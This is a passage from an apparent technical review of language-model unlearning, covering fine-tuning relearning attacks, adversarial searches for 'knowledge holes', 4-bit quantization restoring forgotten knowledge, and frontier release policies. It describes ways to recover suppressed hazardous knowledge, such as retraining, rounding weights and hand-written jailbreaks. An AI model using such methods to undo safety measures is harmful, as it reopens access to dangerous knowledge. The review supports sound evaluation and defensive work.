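A defender could object that fine-tuning on biology papers teaches the model biology instead of restoring what it knew before. In that case, the attack would work just as well on a model that had never known the subject, and the recovery would not show whether unlearning had removed the knowledge.

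Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules out the possibility that a model infers the unlearned facts from its retraining data. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model gets the held-out facts right, that information must have still been in its weights after unlearning.

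This is based on a strict definition of removal. For a question whose answer can't be guessed, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, removing the answer should leave weights that differ only by chance from those that would have resulted if the other answer were true. This means the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 facts and testing on 157. They report a recovery rate,

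accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Dividing by the retrained original model's score accounts for any general benefit of the retraining, such as practice with the question format. Every method that left other abilities nearly intact had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from the model's original training.

A recovery rate of 88% is slightly inflated, because a model can score above zero by guessing. If the original model scores 75% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 33%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% scores 66%. It has regained 41 of the 50 points above guessing, or 82%, so most of the knowledge was still there after unlearning.

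Deeb and Roger also warn that information learned in later fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently than information learned in original training. TOFU uses fine-tuning to teach models about invented authors, so methods that do well on TOFU may be less robust on the dangerous knowledge that developers most want to remove.

Even harmless text can restore forgotten knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it separately on two sets of questions. The first set was about the same authors but didn't ask for their names. The second asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names, and in one setting it restored names when the first set restored none. The second set never contained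 the forgotten names, so the model can't have learned them from it.

Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier conclusion, based on a benchmark, that relearning depends mostly on how closely the new text matches the forgotten topic. The benchmark allowed more training steps on some texts than on others. With equal steps, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On a Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

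Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for an explanation in individual neurons. They estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that probability. Most of the change after unlearning came from neurons that had begun to lower the answer's probability. The neurons that supported the answer kept much of their influence, which they should have lost if unlearning had erased the knowledge. Further training can disturb the opposing neurons, and the model may then give the answer again.

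When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on 1,000 ordinary instructions, accuracy on forgotten questions rose from 0% to between 14% and 64%, depending on the method and model. Guessing gives about 33% on these questions, so the lower figures don't show much by themselves. The results were clearer when the models were retrained on a tenth of the forgotten facts, and accuracy on the rest reached 68% in the worst case.

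Relearning is good evidence that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed if the training text doesn't contain or imply the recovered answers. If it does, the evaluator needs to compare the result with that of a model that never had the knowledge. If that model learns equally fast, the training text is supplying the answers. Deeb and Roger had to remove overlapping questions from WMDP because training on one can reveal the answer to another.

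A failed fine-tuning attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the knowledge may be gone or the developer may have made this kind of fine-tuning difficult, as TAR does.

### Methods that last longer

Some newer methods address the causes of relearning. Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, which consistently reduced relearning and did less harm to the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that stops opposing neurons from forming. When they retrained a Llama model unlearned this way on a tenth of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the others reached 15%, compared with 18–68% for six other methods. A Qwen model reached 5% after retraining on a tenth of the facts and 29% after retraining on three-tenths, so the protection weakens as the attacker gets more data.

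A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering the training data. Deeb and Roger (2024) considered filtering and retraining impractical because the datasets are so large. Li and colleagues objected that users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without text about dual-use biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Most of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues attacked regained the knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

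Filtering takes little compute compared with training, but it only helps a developer who is about to train a new model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompts, so a search tool might supply what training had left out.

Distillation is a compromise between unlearning and retraining from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data. Its outputs closely matched the other model's, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored its old ability. When they instead trained a randomly initialized model on an unlearned model's outputs, it learned the behavior without the hidden knowledge.

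To save computing power, they also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy then needs more training to recover its other abilities. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, took 60–80% of the computing power, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. For a large model, this method would still take far more computing power than the few hundred training steps that most unlearning methods use.

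### When suppression may be enough

People want models to unlearn things for different reasons. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) suggest in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that data-protection law may require a company to remove a person's information from the weights, whereas blocking harmful knowledge may require only controlling what the model says.

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for the second use, models that companies run on their own servers. Users of such a model can't perturb its activations or retrain it without the company's help. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the best prompt attack raised WMDP accuracy by only 1 to 14 points, and no unlearned model got above 39%, compared with 70% for the original. Unlearning therefore makes the knowledge considerably harder to extract through a chat window, but not impossible. Deeb and Roger cite hand-written jailbreaks that extracted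 knowledge from an RMU model after many automated attacks had failed.

Li and colleagues also suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This reduces the harm when unlearning removes too much, but it is possible only while the company controls access.

The arrangement is less secure if customers can fine-tune the model through the company's interface. They might accidentally undo the unlearning, as the experiments with ordinary instructions show. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method uses the same kind of curvature matrix as CrispEdit to find a weight change that suppresses the forget set while altering outputs on the retain set as little as possible. Fine-tuning weakens the effect, but the company can store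 the weight change and add it again afterward. This often restored the unlearning and worked better than reusing the changes from other methods. The method has no formal guarantee, so the company would still have to test each customer's model after adding the change.

All of this depends on the weights staying private. If someone steals them or the company later publishes them, anyone who has them can run the fine-tuning attacks, and the low WMDP score from the original release will no longer describe what the model can do.

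## Knowledge holes: what unlearning removes outside the benchmark

Unlearning can also remove more than the developer intended. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just et al., 2025) found that unlearned models often responded with gibberish to harmless questions, such as how to catch a butterfly or how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. Some of these models scored almost as well on standard benchmarks as they had before unlearning. The faults were accidental, and nobody had tried to hide them.

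### What counts as a hole

Ko and colleagues call a prompt a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition separates side effects from the intended result, such as a model no longer being able to explain how to make a weapon.

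They looked for holes left by four unlearning methods. LLMU and GAKL use gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make text in the forget set less likely. LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, and GAKL penalizes departures from the original model's outputs on the retain set. NPOGD treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid and trains normally on the retain set. RMU pushes the activations for dangerous text toward a random vector.

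Ko and colleagues applied the first three methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a forget set of 50 harmful samples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. For RMU, they used the Zephyr-7B checkpoint that Li and colleagues had released, with 200 texts from WMDP's biology corpus as the forget set.

### Two ways of searching

One search covers topics close to the forget set. A language model picks key terms from each sample and writes a harmless question about each term. From a text about explosives, for example, it might pick "potassium nitrate" and write a question about how farmers use it. Another model then removes invalid questions and any whose answers are in the forget set. This left 161 "adjacent" questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

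The other search covers more distant topics and adapts to each unlearned model. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, called the policy, to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. A judge model gives the policy a reward of 0 for an invalid question and 10 for a valid question that the unlearned model answers with gibberish. Any other valid question receives a reward in between, which is higher for a worse answer. The policy also gets a bonus for variety, so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful question.

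Ko and colleagues kept the questions that scored 10 during this training, filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates. The resulting "latent" sets had 75 questions for RMU, 300 for NPOGD and 350 each for LLMU and GAKL.

### What the benchmarks showed

A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means an incomplete or unintelligible answer. The table gives the share of answers that scored 1 after unlearning, and three benchmark scores before and after. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

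| Method | Adjacent, scoring 1 | Latent, scoring 1 | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 79.9 → 69.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 81.3 → 81.2 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

Before unlearning, none of the answers to adjacent questions scored 1, and at most 1% of the answers to latent questions did.

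RMU is the clearest case of damage that benchmarks miss. It barely changed the model's benchmark scores, yet the model gave the worst possible answer to almost half the adjacent questions. An attentive evaluator would have noticed the drops on ARC-Easy and MT-Bench with LLMU and GAKL. A fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, showed improvements for LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, but these methods had used its questions as their retain set.

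Ko and colleagues later ran LLMU three times with a different setup that changed all the weights. The average MT-Bench score was 6.62, close to the original 6.70, but about 24% of adjacent answers still scored 1. So LLMU can also leave holes without much effect on MT-Bench.

Most of the adjacent damage in the main LLMU run came after step 600. At that step, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget set, and only one of the 161 adjacent answers scored 1. At step 740, the harmful answers were gone, but 62 adjacent answers scored 1. A developer who insists on a harm score of zero may therefore lose a lot of harmless knowledge for a small gain. But stopping early doesn't prevent every hole, because the reinforcement learning search also found failures at step 600.

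### How often users would meet a hole

The 98.7% for RMU means that the model's answers to 74 of the 75 latent questions scored 1. Ko and colleagues had kept those questions because the model failed on them, so the figure mostly shows that the failures repeat, not how often the model fails on ordinary questions. The 75.2% for GAKL is closer to a failure rate on ordinary questions because nobody chose the adjacent questions based on the model's results, but those questions all concern terms from harmful text.

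Some of the latent questions may not be holes by the definition above, because the filter did not require the original model to answer them well. The original Mistral model averaged only about 6 out of 10 on them, and the original Zephyr model averaged 7.7 on the questions found for RMU.

Engineers who test cars and aircraft make a similar distinction. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate finding a failure from estimating the probability of failure, and say that certification needs the estimate. For knowledge holes, that would be

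P(the original model answers well, the unlearned model answers badly, and the forget set does not hold the answer),

for a question drawn at random from those that users actually send. An evaluator could collect 10,000 such questions, run both models on them and count the holes. If there were 30, the rate would be about 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.4%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes a similar approach to misbehavior, using de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models will misbehave after release.

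This kind of sampling works much better for holes than for backdoors, because users have no reason to seek out holes and will usually encounter them at about the rate found in the sample. The 3/N bound is therefore useful if we find no holes in a representative sample.

For rarer holes, the evaluator could combine a search with importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues review. The search favors questions likely to fail, and the evaluator then weights each result by how likely the question is in real use relative to the search. If a virus question is 100 times as likely in the search as in real use, a failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure. The evaluator would need to record successes as well as failures, and estimate how likely each question is in both settings. The latent sets contain only failures, so this method can't turn them into a failure rate.

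*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured damage without selecting for passages on which the model failed. The study made models forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, then tested one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, with multiple-choice questions. Under plain gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic and 2.9 points on unrelated topics. These losses are far smaller than one might expect from the 98.7% figure, but the intended forgetting was also weak, and the loss on unrelated topics was almost a third of the loss on the forgotten passages.

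### Why harmless questions fail

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe unlearning as an accidental backdoor. The model learns to link terms in the forget set with disrupted activations, so a harmless question that contains one of those terms can cause the same disruption. To test this, they replaced one of the wrong options in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. This shouldn't have made the questions much harder, but accuracy was 19% lower than the original model's with RMU, and 43% lower on average with six methods based on preference training.

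The effect can be larger when the dangerous material comes first. In *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an RMU model scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions but 29.4% when each one followed a question from WMDP. Guessing would give 25%. Running MMLU and WMDP separately doesn't test this combination. In another example, the model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced nonsense when the same question followed a short preface about biosecurity.

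RA², which Ling and colleagues propose, pulls the activations for dangerous text toward nearby activations from ordinary text instead of toward a random vector. A model treated with RA² scored 56.6% on ordinary MMLU questions and 43.0% when they followed a WMDP question. The choice of target therefore seems to matter a lot, although the score still drops by more than 13 points.

### Filling the holes

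The first of two repairs Ko and colleagues tried on the LLMU model was to fine-tune it on the holes they had found. With ordinary training, none of the adjacent answers still scored 1, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget set. With training to match the original model's output probabilities, the adjacent answers also recovered, but harmful answers rose to 90%. A new search still found holes in both versions.

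The second repair was to add the holes to the retain set, run the unlearning again until the harmful answers were gone, search for new holes and repeat. The table shows the share of answers that scored 1:

| Round | Adjacent questions | Latent questions found in that round |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

The last column couldn't have fallen much, because each search again kept only questions the model had failed. The column shows that holes remained, but not whether their number rose or fell, or whether the repair created them or the earlier search had missed them.

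The adjacent questions are better evidence that holes opened, because they were the same every time. Failures rose from 13 in the first round to 105 in the second. Of the 161 questions, 100 were in the retain set, so at least 44 of the 105 failures were on questions that the training was supposed to protect. Some of the increase may be chance, since results also varied widely between the three runs that changed all the weights.

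Ko and colleagues see a persistent trade-off between removing harmful content and preserving benign knowledge. A likely reason is that the retain set constrains the model only on the questions it contains. When new questions are added, training has to suppress the harmful answers through a different weight change, which can damage other benign knowledge.

The experiment's design may have made this worse. Ko and colleagues kept the retain set at 817 questions, so the 700 they added replaced 700 from TruthfulQA, which were then no longer protected. A larger retain set might have worked better.

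Developers could also try to predict the damage before unlearning. Su and colleagues trained a predictor that compares the forget set with other text, and found that damage tends to be greater when the two are close. It is unclear how well the predictor works, because for one unlearning method they report a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of at least 0.86 in one analysis and 0.59 in another. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds more damage close to the forget set, and proposes sampling nearby retain examples more often during unlearning.

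### Holes in models that read images

In August 2026, You, Chen and colleagues extended the work to models that take both images and text (*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*). Their forget set had 6,128 unsafe question-and-answer pairs about images. To make 800 probe prompts, they took harmless patterns from the unsafe answers, such as a list of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B", and reused them in requests about everyday subjects such as cooking.

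They tested several unlearning methods on two models. PO trains a model to say it doesn't know, and SPAR is their proposed repair. MM-Vet is a general test of image understanding. A judge model scored the answers to the probes from 1 to 10.

| Model | Version | Attack success on harmful requests | MM-Vet | Probes refused | Answer quality on probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 1.3% | 7.17 |
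| | PO | 5.4% | 23.4 | 32.5% | 3.96 |
| | RMU | 0% | 25.3 | 2.9% | 1.47 |
| | SPAR | 0% | 25.4 | 2.2% | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | original | 17.0% | 47.3 | 3.5% | 7.19 |
| | PO | 5.6% | 56.9 | 30.5% | 2.67 |
| | RMU | 0% | 44.3 | 6.9% | 1.19 |
| | SPAR | 80.3% | 54.0 | 3.5% | 7.16 |

RMU again did well on the general test and very badly on the probes. But LLaVA's score on another benchmark, which uses questions from blind people about their photographs, fell from 39.6 to 31.7 with RMU and to 29.1 with PO.

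SPAR is based on the assumption that the general form of an answer and its dangerous content lie along different directions in the activations. It finds the strongest directions in a frozen copy of the model that You and colleagues first fine-tuned on the retain set. It then filters them out before calculating the forgetting loss, so that training doesn't penalize them. SPAR also trains the model on the form of the unsafe answers without their content, by masking specific terms and blanking the image.

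SPAR has to take the directions it protects from a frozen copy of the model. When You and colleagues took them from the model being trained instead, attack success on LLaVA stayed at 70.8%. They think the model had moved harmful content into the protected directions.

SPAR made Qwen far less safe. You et al. suggest that Qwen's smaller activation vectors mix form with content, and that SPAR may have treated refusals as a general pattern. Without the filtering, attack success was 18.7%, still slightly above the original 17.0%, so filtering can't be the only problem.

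The LLaVA result also needs a harder test. SPAR trains on the form of the unsafe answers, and the probes reuse patterns from those answers, so high scores on the probes may not carry over to other harmless questions. You et al. suggest using reinforcement learning to find holes automatically, but they have not run such a search on the repaired model.

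## Unlearned knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Developers usually train and test a model with 16 bits per weight (full precision). Before deploying it, they often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This rounding, called quantization, shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5 at 4 bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing a model after unlearning can also bring back much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

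### How rounding hides a change

A simple quantizer divides each weight by a step s, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies by s again. For N bits, the step is

s = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 0.8, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 0.8/8 = 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the values round to 0.31875 and 0.3375, so nearly all of the change remains.

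Some small changes survive rounding. A move from 0.349 to 0.351 crosses the boundary at 0.35, so the rounded weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, a change 50 times as large as the original. If weights lie at random between the boundaries, a change of 0.02 crosses one about a fifth of the time. Rounding therefore erases most small changes and exaggerates a few, and an experiment is needed to find out whether those few keep the knowledge suppressed.

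### What came back at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark with two sets of text. In NEWS, a model has to forget some BBC articles it learned in fine-tuning, and in BOOKS, the Harry Potter novels. For each set, MUSE also includes a comparison model that was never trained on the text to be forgotten.

They ran gradient ascent and NPO (the forgetting half of NPOGD). They tried each method alone, with ordinary training on the retain set ("retain training"), and with a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs on that set ("output matching").

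The table shows how closely the models' text matched the forgotten material, on a scale from 0 to 100, first at full precision and then at 4 bits. "Verbatim" means continuing a passage, and "questions" means answering questions about it.

| Model | NEWS, verbatim | NEWS, questions | BOOKS, verbatim | BOOKS, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
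| Comparison (never saw the text) | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent, output matching | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |
| NPO, output matching | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 |

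At full precision, all four unlearned models reproduced less of the text than the comparison model. After rounding to 4 bits, they all reproduced more, and on NEWS three of them reproduced about as much as the rounded original. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors gave almost the same results on NEWS as simple rounding.

Scores on the retain set usually rose too. For the model unlearned on BOOKS with gradient ascent and output matching, rounding raised the score from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 after rounding. Such a rise would be expected if rounding had undone the unlearning along with its side effects.

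Zhang and colleagues report that at full precision, models unlearned with these four methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and that at 4 bits they kept 83%. The 83% figure depends heavily on the baseline, because rounding also damages the original model. In their example of a rise from 13% to 89%, the 89% is the unlearned model's 4-bit score divided by the rounded original's (75.6/85.3). Across the whole table, the unlearned models' 4-bit scores average about 86% of the rounded original's but only 62% of the full-precision original's.

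These percentages are also not shares of memorized facts, since the comparison model was not trained on the articles and still gets about half the original's score on NEWS questions. A later table in the paper gives higher full-precision scores for three of the BOOKS models, such as 23.8 instead of 13.0, but the same 4-bit scores. The return is still large by any of these measures.

The recovery was smaller on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Rounding raised question-answering scores from 27.6 to 49.3 after gradient ascent and from 36.1 to 42.7 after NPO, compared with 76.4 for the original model. Zhang and colleagues also tested RMU on BOOKS, where the verbatim score rose from 14.2 to 50.5. But that model scored zero on the retain set before rounding, so the result is weak evidence of how rounding affects RMU when it works properly.

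### Why protecting other behavior makes it worse

Unlearning methods usually protect a model's other behavior by changing the weights as little as possible. The unlearning benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed use learning rates of at most 0.00001, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained at rates of up to 0.0003. A penalty on the retain set limits the changes further. Smaller changes are more likely to be erased when the weights are rounded.

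Plain gradient ascent has no such penalty, and its forget-set scores stayed at zero after rounding. But it had destroyed the model, so it also scored zero on the retain set.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the weight changes in a model unlearned on NEWS with gradient ascent and retain training. About 83% of the weights had not changed, and the average change was 0.00003. After 4-bit rounding, at least 99.9% of the weights matched those of the original model, also rounded to 4 bits.

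Mishra and Mehreen calculated their steps over whole matrices or the whole model, so they are wider than those of quantizers that work on small blocks. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the narrowest step of a common 4-bit format in Llama-3.1-8B at about 0.00084. That is still 28 times the average change that Mishra and Mehreen found, although they measured it in a different model.

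### Mixed results in later studies

Later work confirms that rounding can undo unlearning but doesn't show that it usually does. Mishra and Mehreen found the same effect with the method above. Rounding raised the verbatim score from 0 to 24.4 and the question score from 24.3 to 49.5. However, their unlearned model was broken before rounding, scoring only 0.7 on the retain set, and rounding repaired it, raising that score to 49.0.

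Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same six methods as Zhang and colleagues and found that almost no unlearned knowledge returned at 4 bits. In some cases, unlearning had removed little in the first place. On NEWS, gradient ascent with retain training had lowered the verbatim score only from 56.9 to 52.2. On BOOKS, though, the same method lowered the verbatim score to zero and left the retain score almost unchanged at 68.7. The verbatim score stayed at zero after rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen it rise to 17.9. The same method can therefore give two developers opposite results, probably because their training settings differ.

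Sadhu and colleagues tested six earlier methods on two models with 8 billion weights, using MUSE and three WMDP subjects. In 44 of the 48 combinations, rounding raised the score on the forgotten material by less than 5 points or lowered it. The largest rise was 13 points. The second largest may matter more in practice, because the model still scored well on MMLU (71.5%). Unlearning had lowered its score on cybersecurity questions from 53.7% to 33.3%, and rounding raised it to 44.3%.

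Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) examined 150 unlearned versions of a model with one billion weights in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. In the versions that had forgotten the material and stayed useful, rounding the weights to 4 bits barely changed most measures of remaining knowledge. The researchers also warn against treating a lower score after rounding as better forgetting. Rounding can make a model write less well, so its answers match the forgotten text less closely even if the knowledge is still there. They therefore count a change in either direction as a sign that the measure is unreliable.

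### Methods that survive rounding

One possible remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001 and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and output matching on BOOKS, the verbatim score then stayed at about 16 after rounding instead of rising to 75.6. But the retain score after rounding was 35.5, compared with 51.3 for the ordinary method. When retain training replaced output matching, the retain score stayed much higher, but the model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

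Abitante and colleagues used LoRA at a high learning rate and merged the result into the weights before rounding. On BOOKS, gradient ascent with output matching then brought both forgetting scores to zero. After rounding to 4 bits, the verbatim score was 0.14 and the other stayed at zero. The retain score fell from 62.2 to 50.3, but rounding the original model also lowered its score to 51.1, so unlearning added almost nothing to the loss. On NEWS, the same approach removed almost nothing, even at full precision.

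Sadhu and colleagues go further and enlarge every small change in the selected parts of the model to at least one rounding step. Their Llama model's score on WMDP biology questions fell from 76.3% to 43.0%, and then to 39.0% when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. The model also lost 3 points on MMLU. The change survives rounding, but 39% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Several other methods also hold up fairly well under rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised the verbatim score on NEWS by 4.7 points, to 5.8, and the question score by 9.4 points, to 28.8. Neither score rose on BOOKS. *KUDA* (2026) found that knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, but that the model lost some usefulness at 4. In *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), rounding to 4 bits had a marginal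 effect on one model, had no effect on a second, and strengthened the forgetting in a third.

A cruder training algorithm can also help unlearning survive rounding. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) compared several and found that the one most robust to rounding also removed the least knowledge at full precision and left the model least useful.

Mishra and Mehreen's own remedy pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original outputs, which they expected to require larger weight changes. It did not work in their experiments. Every version they tested had a verbatim score of at least 24 after rounding, about the same as or worse than without the remedy.

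### The model tested and the model in use

Rounding is only one of the things that can happen to a model between a test and its use. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, used gradient ascent to make Llama 3 8B forget invented authors from TOFU. They stored the change in a LoRA adapter, which a developer can keep separate or merge into the weights. They then measured how well several versions of the model answered the forgotten questions:

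| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions |
|---|---|
| Separate adapter | 2.8% |
| Separate adapter after simulated 4-bit rounding | 26.2% |
| Merged, 16 bits | 7.0% |
| Merged, 8 bits | 11.0% |
| Merged, 4 bits | 1.4% |
| Separate adapter after 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions | 43.6% |

For comparison, models on which unlearning had failed scored about 60%. The simulated result is less reliable than the others, because the same simulation at 8 bits gave even models that had unlearned nothing a score of zero. The real versions also differ. Among the merged models, accuracy rose at 8 bits and fell at 4, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. A developer who tests only the 16-bit and 4-bit versions therefore can't assume that the 8-bit version's accuracy lies between theirs.

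Khan and Sohel propose a fix that simulates rounding during training. Accuracy on the forgotten questions stayed below 5% in every version they tested, but accuracy on the retained questions also fell below 5%, compared with 52% for ordinary gradient ascent.

Quantization can bring back harmful behavior as well as unlearned knowledge, so a model that looks harmless when tested at full precision can misbehave when deployed in quantized form.

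An evaluation result therefore applies to one set of weights, run at one precision and with particular settings. Compression, merging and further training each produce a different model, which needs its own tests. A company that serves a 4-bit model should test it, even if it has already tested the 16-bit version. To make a result traceable, a developer can record a hash of the tested file and the software and settings used to run it.

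Developers who publish weights can't control what others do with them, but they can test the common rounded formats before release, since rounding a model takes much less work than training it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark that includes rounding and retraining as stress tests, recommends saving such tests for the final audit before deployment instead of running them throughout development. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies both tests to models that take images and text.

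To interpret the results, an evaluator also needs to round the original model in the same way and, if one exists, a model that never had the knowledge. On NEWS, for instance, rounding the original model to 4 bits lowers its verbatim score from 58.4 to 34, so a score of 34 from an unlearned model at 4 bits is not evidence of forgetting.

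## What release rules ask evaluations to establish

Release rules determine which tests a model must undergo and whether a developer must repeat them after changing its weights. Companies write some of these rules for themselves, and governments have begun to write others. Nearly all of the rules concern what a model can do or how it behaves, and few address whether someone has tampered with it.

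### The rules in late 2026

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and explains why Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to deploy, and the policy sets no test score that would rule out deployment.

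The first version, from 2023, was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to setting a condition for deployment. Before deploying a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests of its abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous threshold. OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory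 group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of a model that reaches the top threshold, Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, shortly after a separate security incident, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and called for stronger safeguards before release. These findings slowed development and changed the conditions for release, but did not rule a release out.

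Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) works similarly. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It makes the model generally available only if an internal governance body accepts the argument.

Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise to evaluate the risks and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched for evaluators and found none.

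State laws in the US concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law doesn't set a standard that models must pass, but it gives legal force to a company's own rules. A developer that promised not to release models above some threshold, and then released one, could face a fine.

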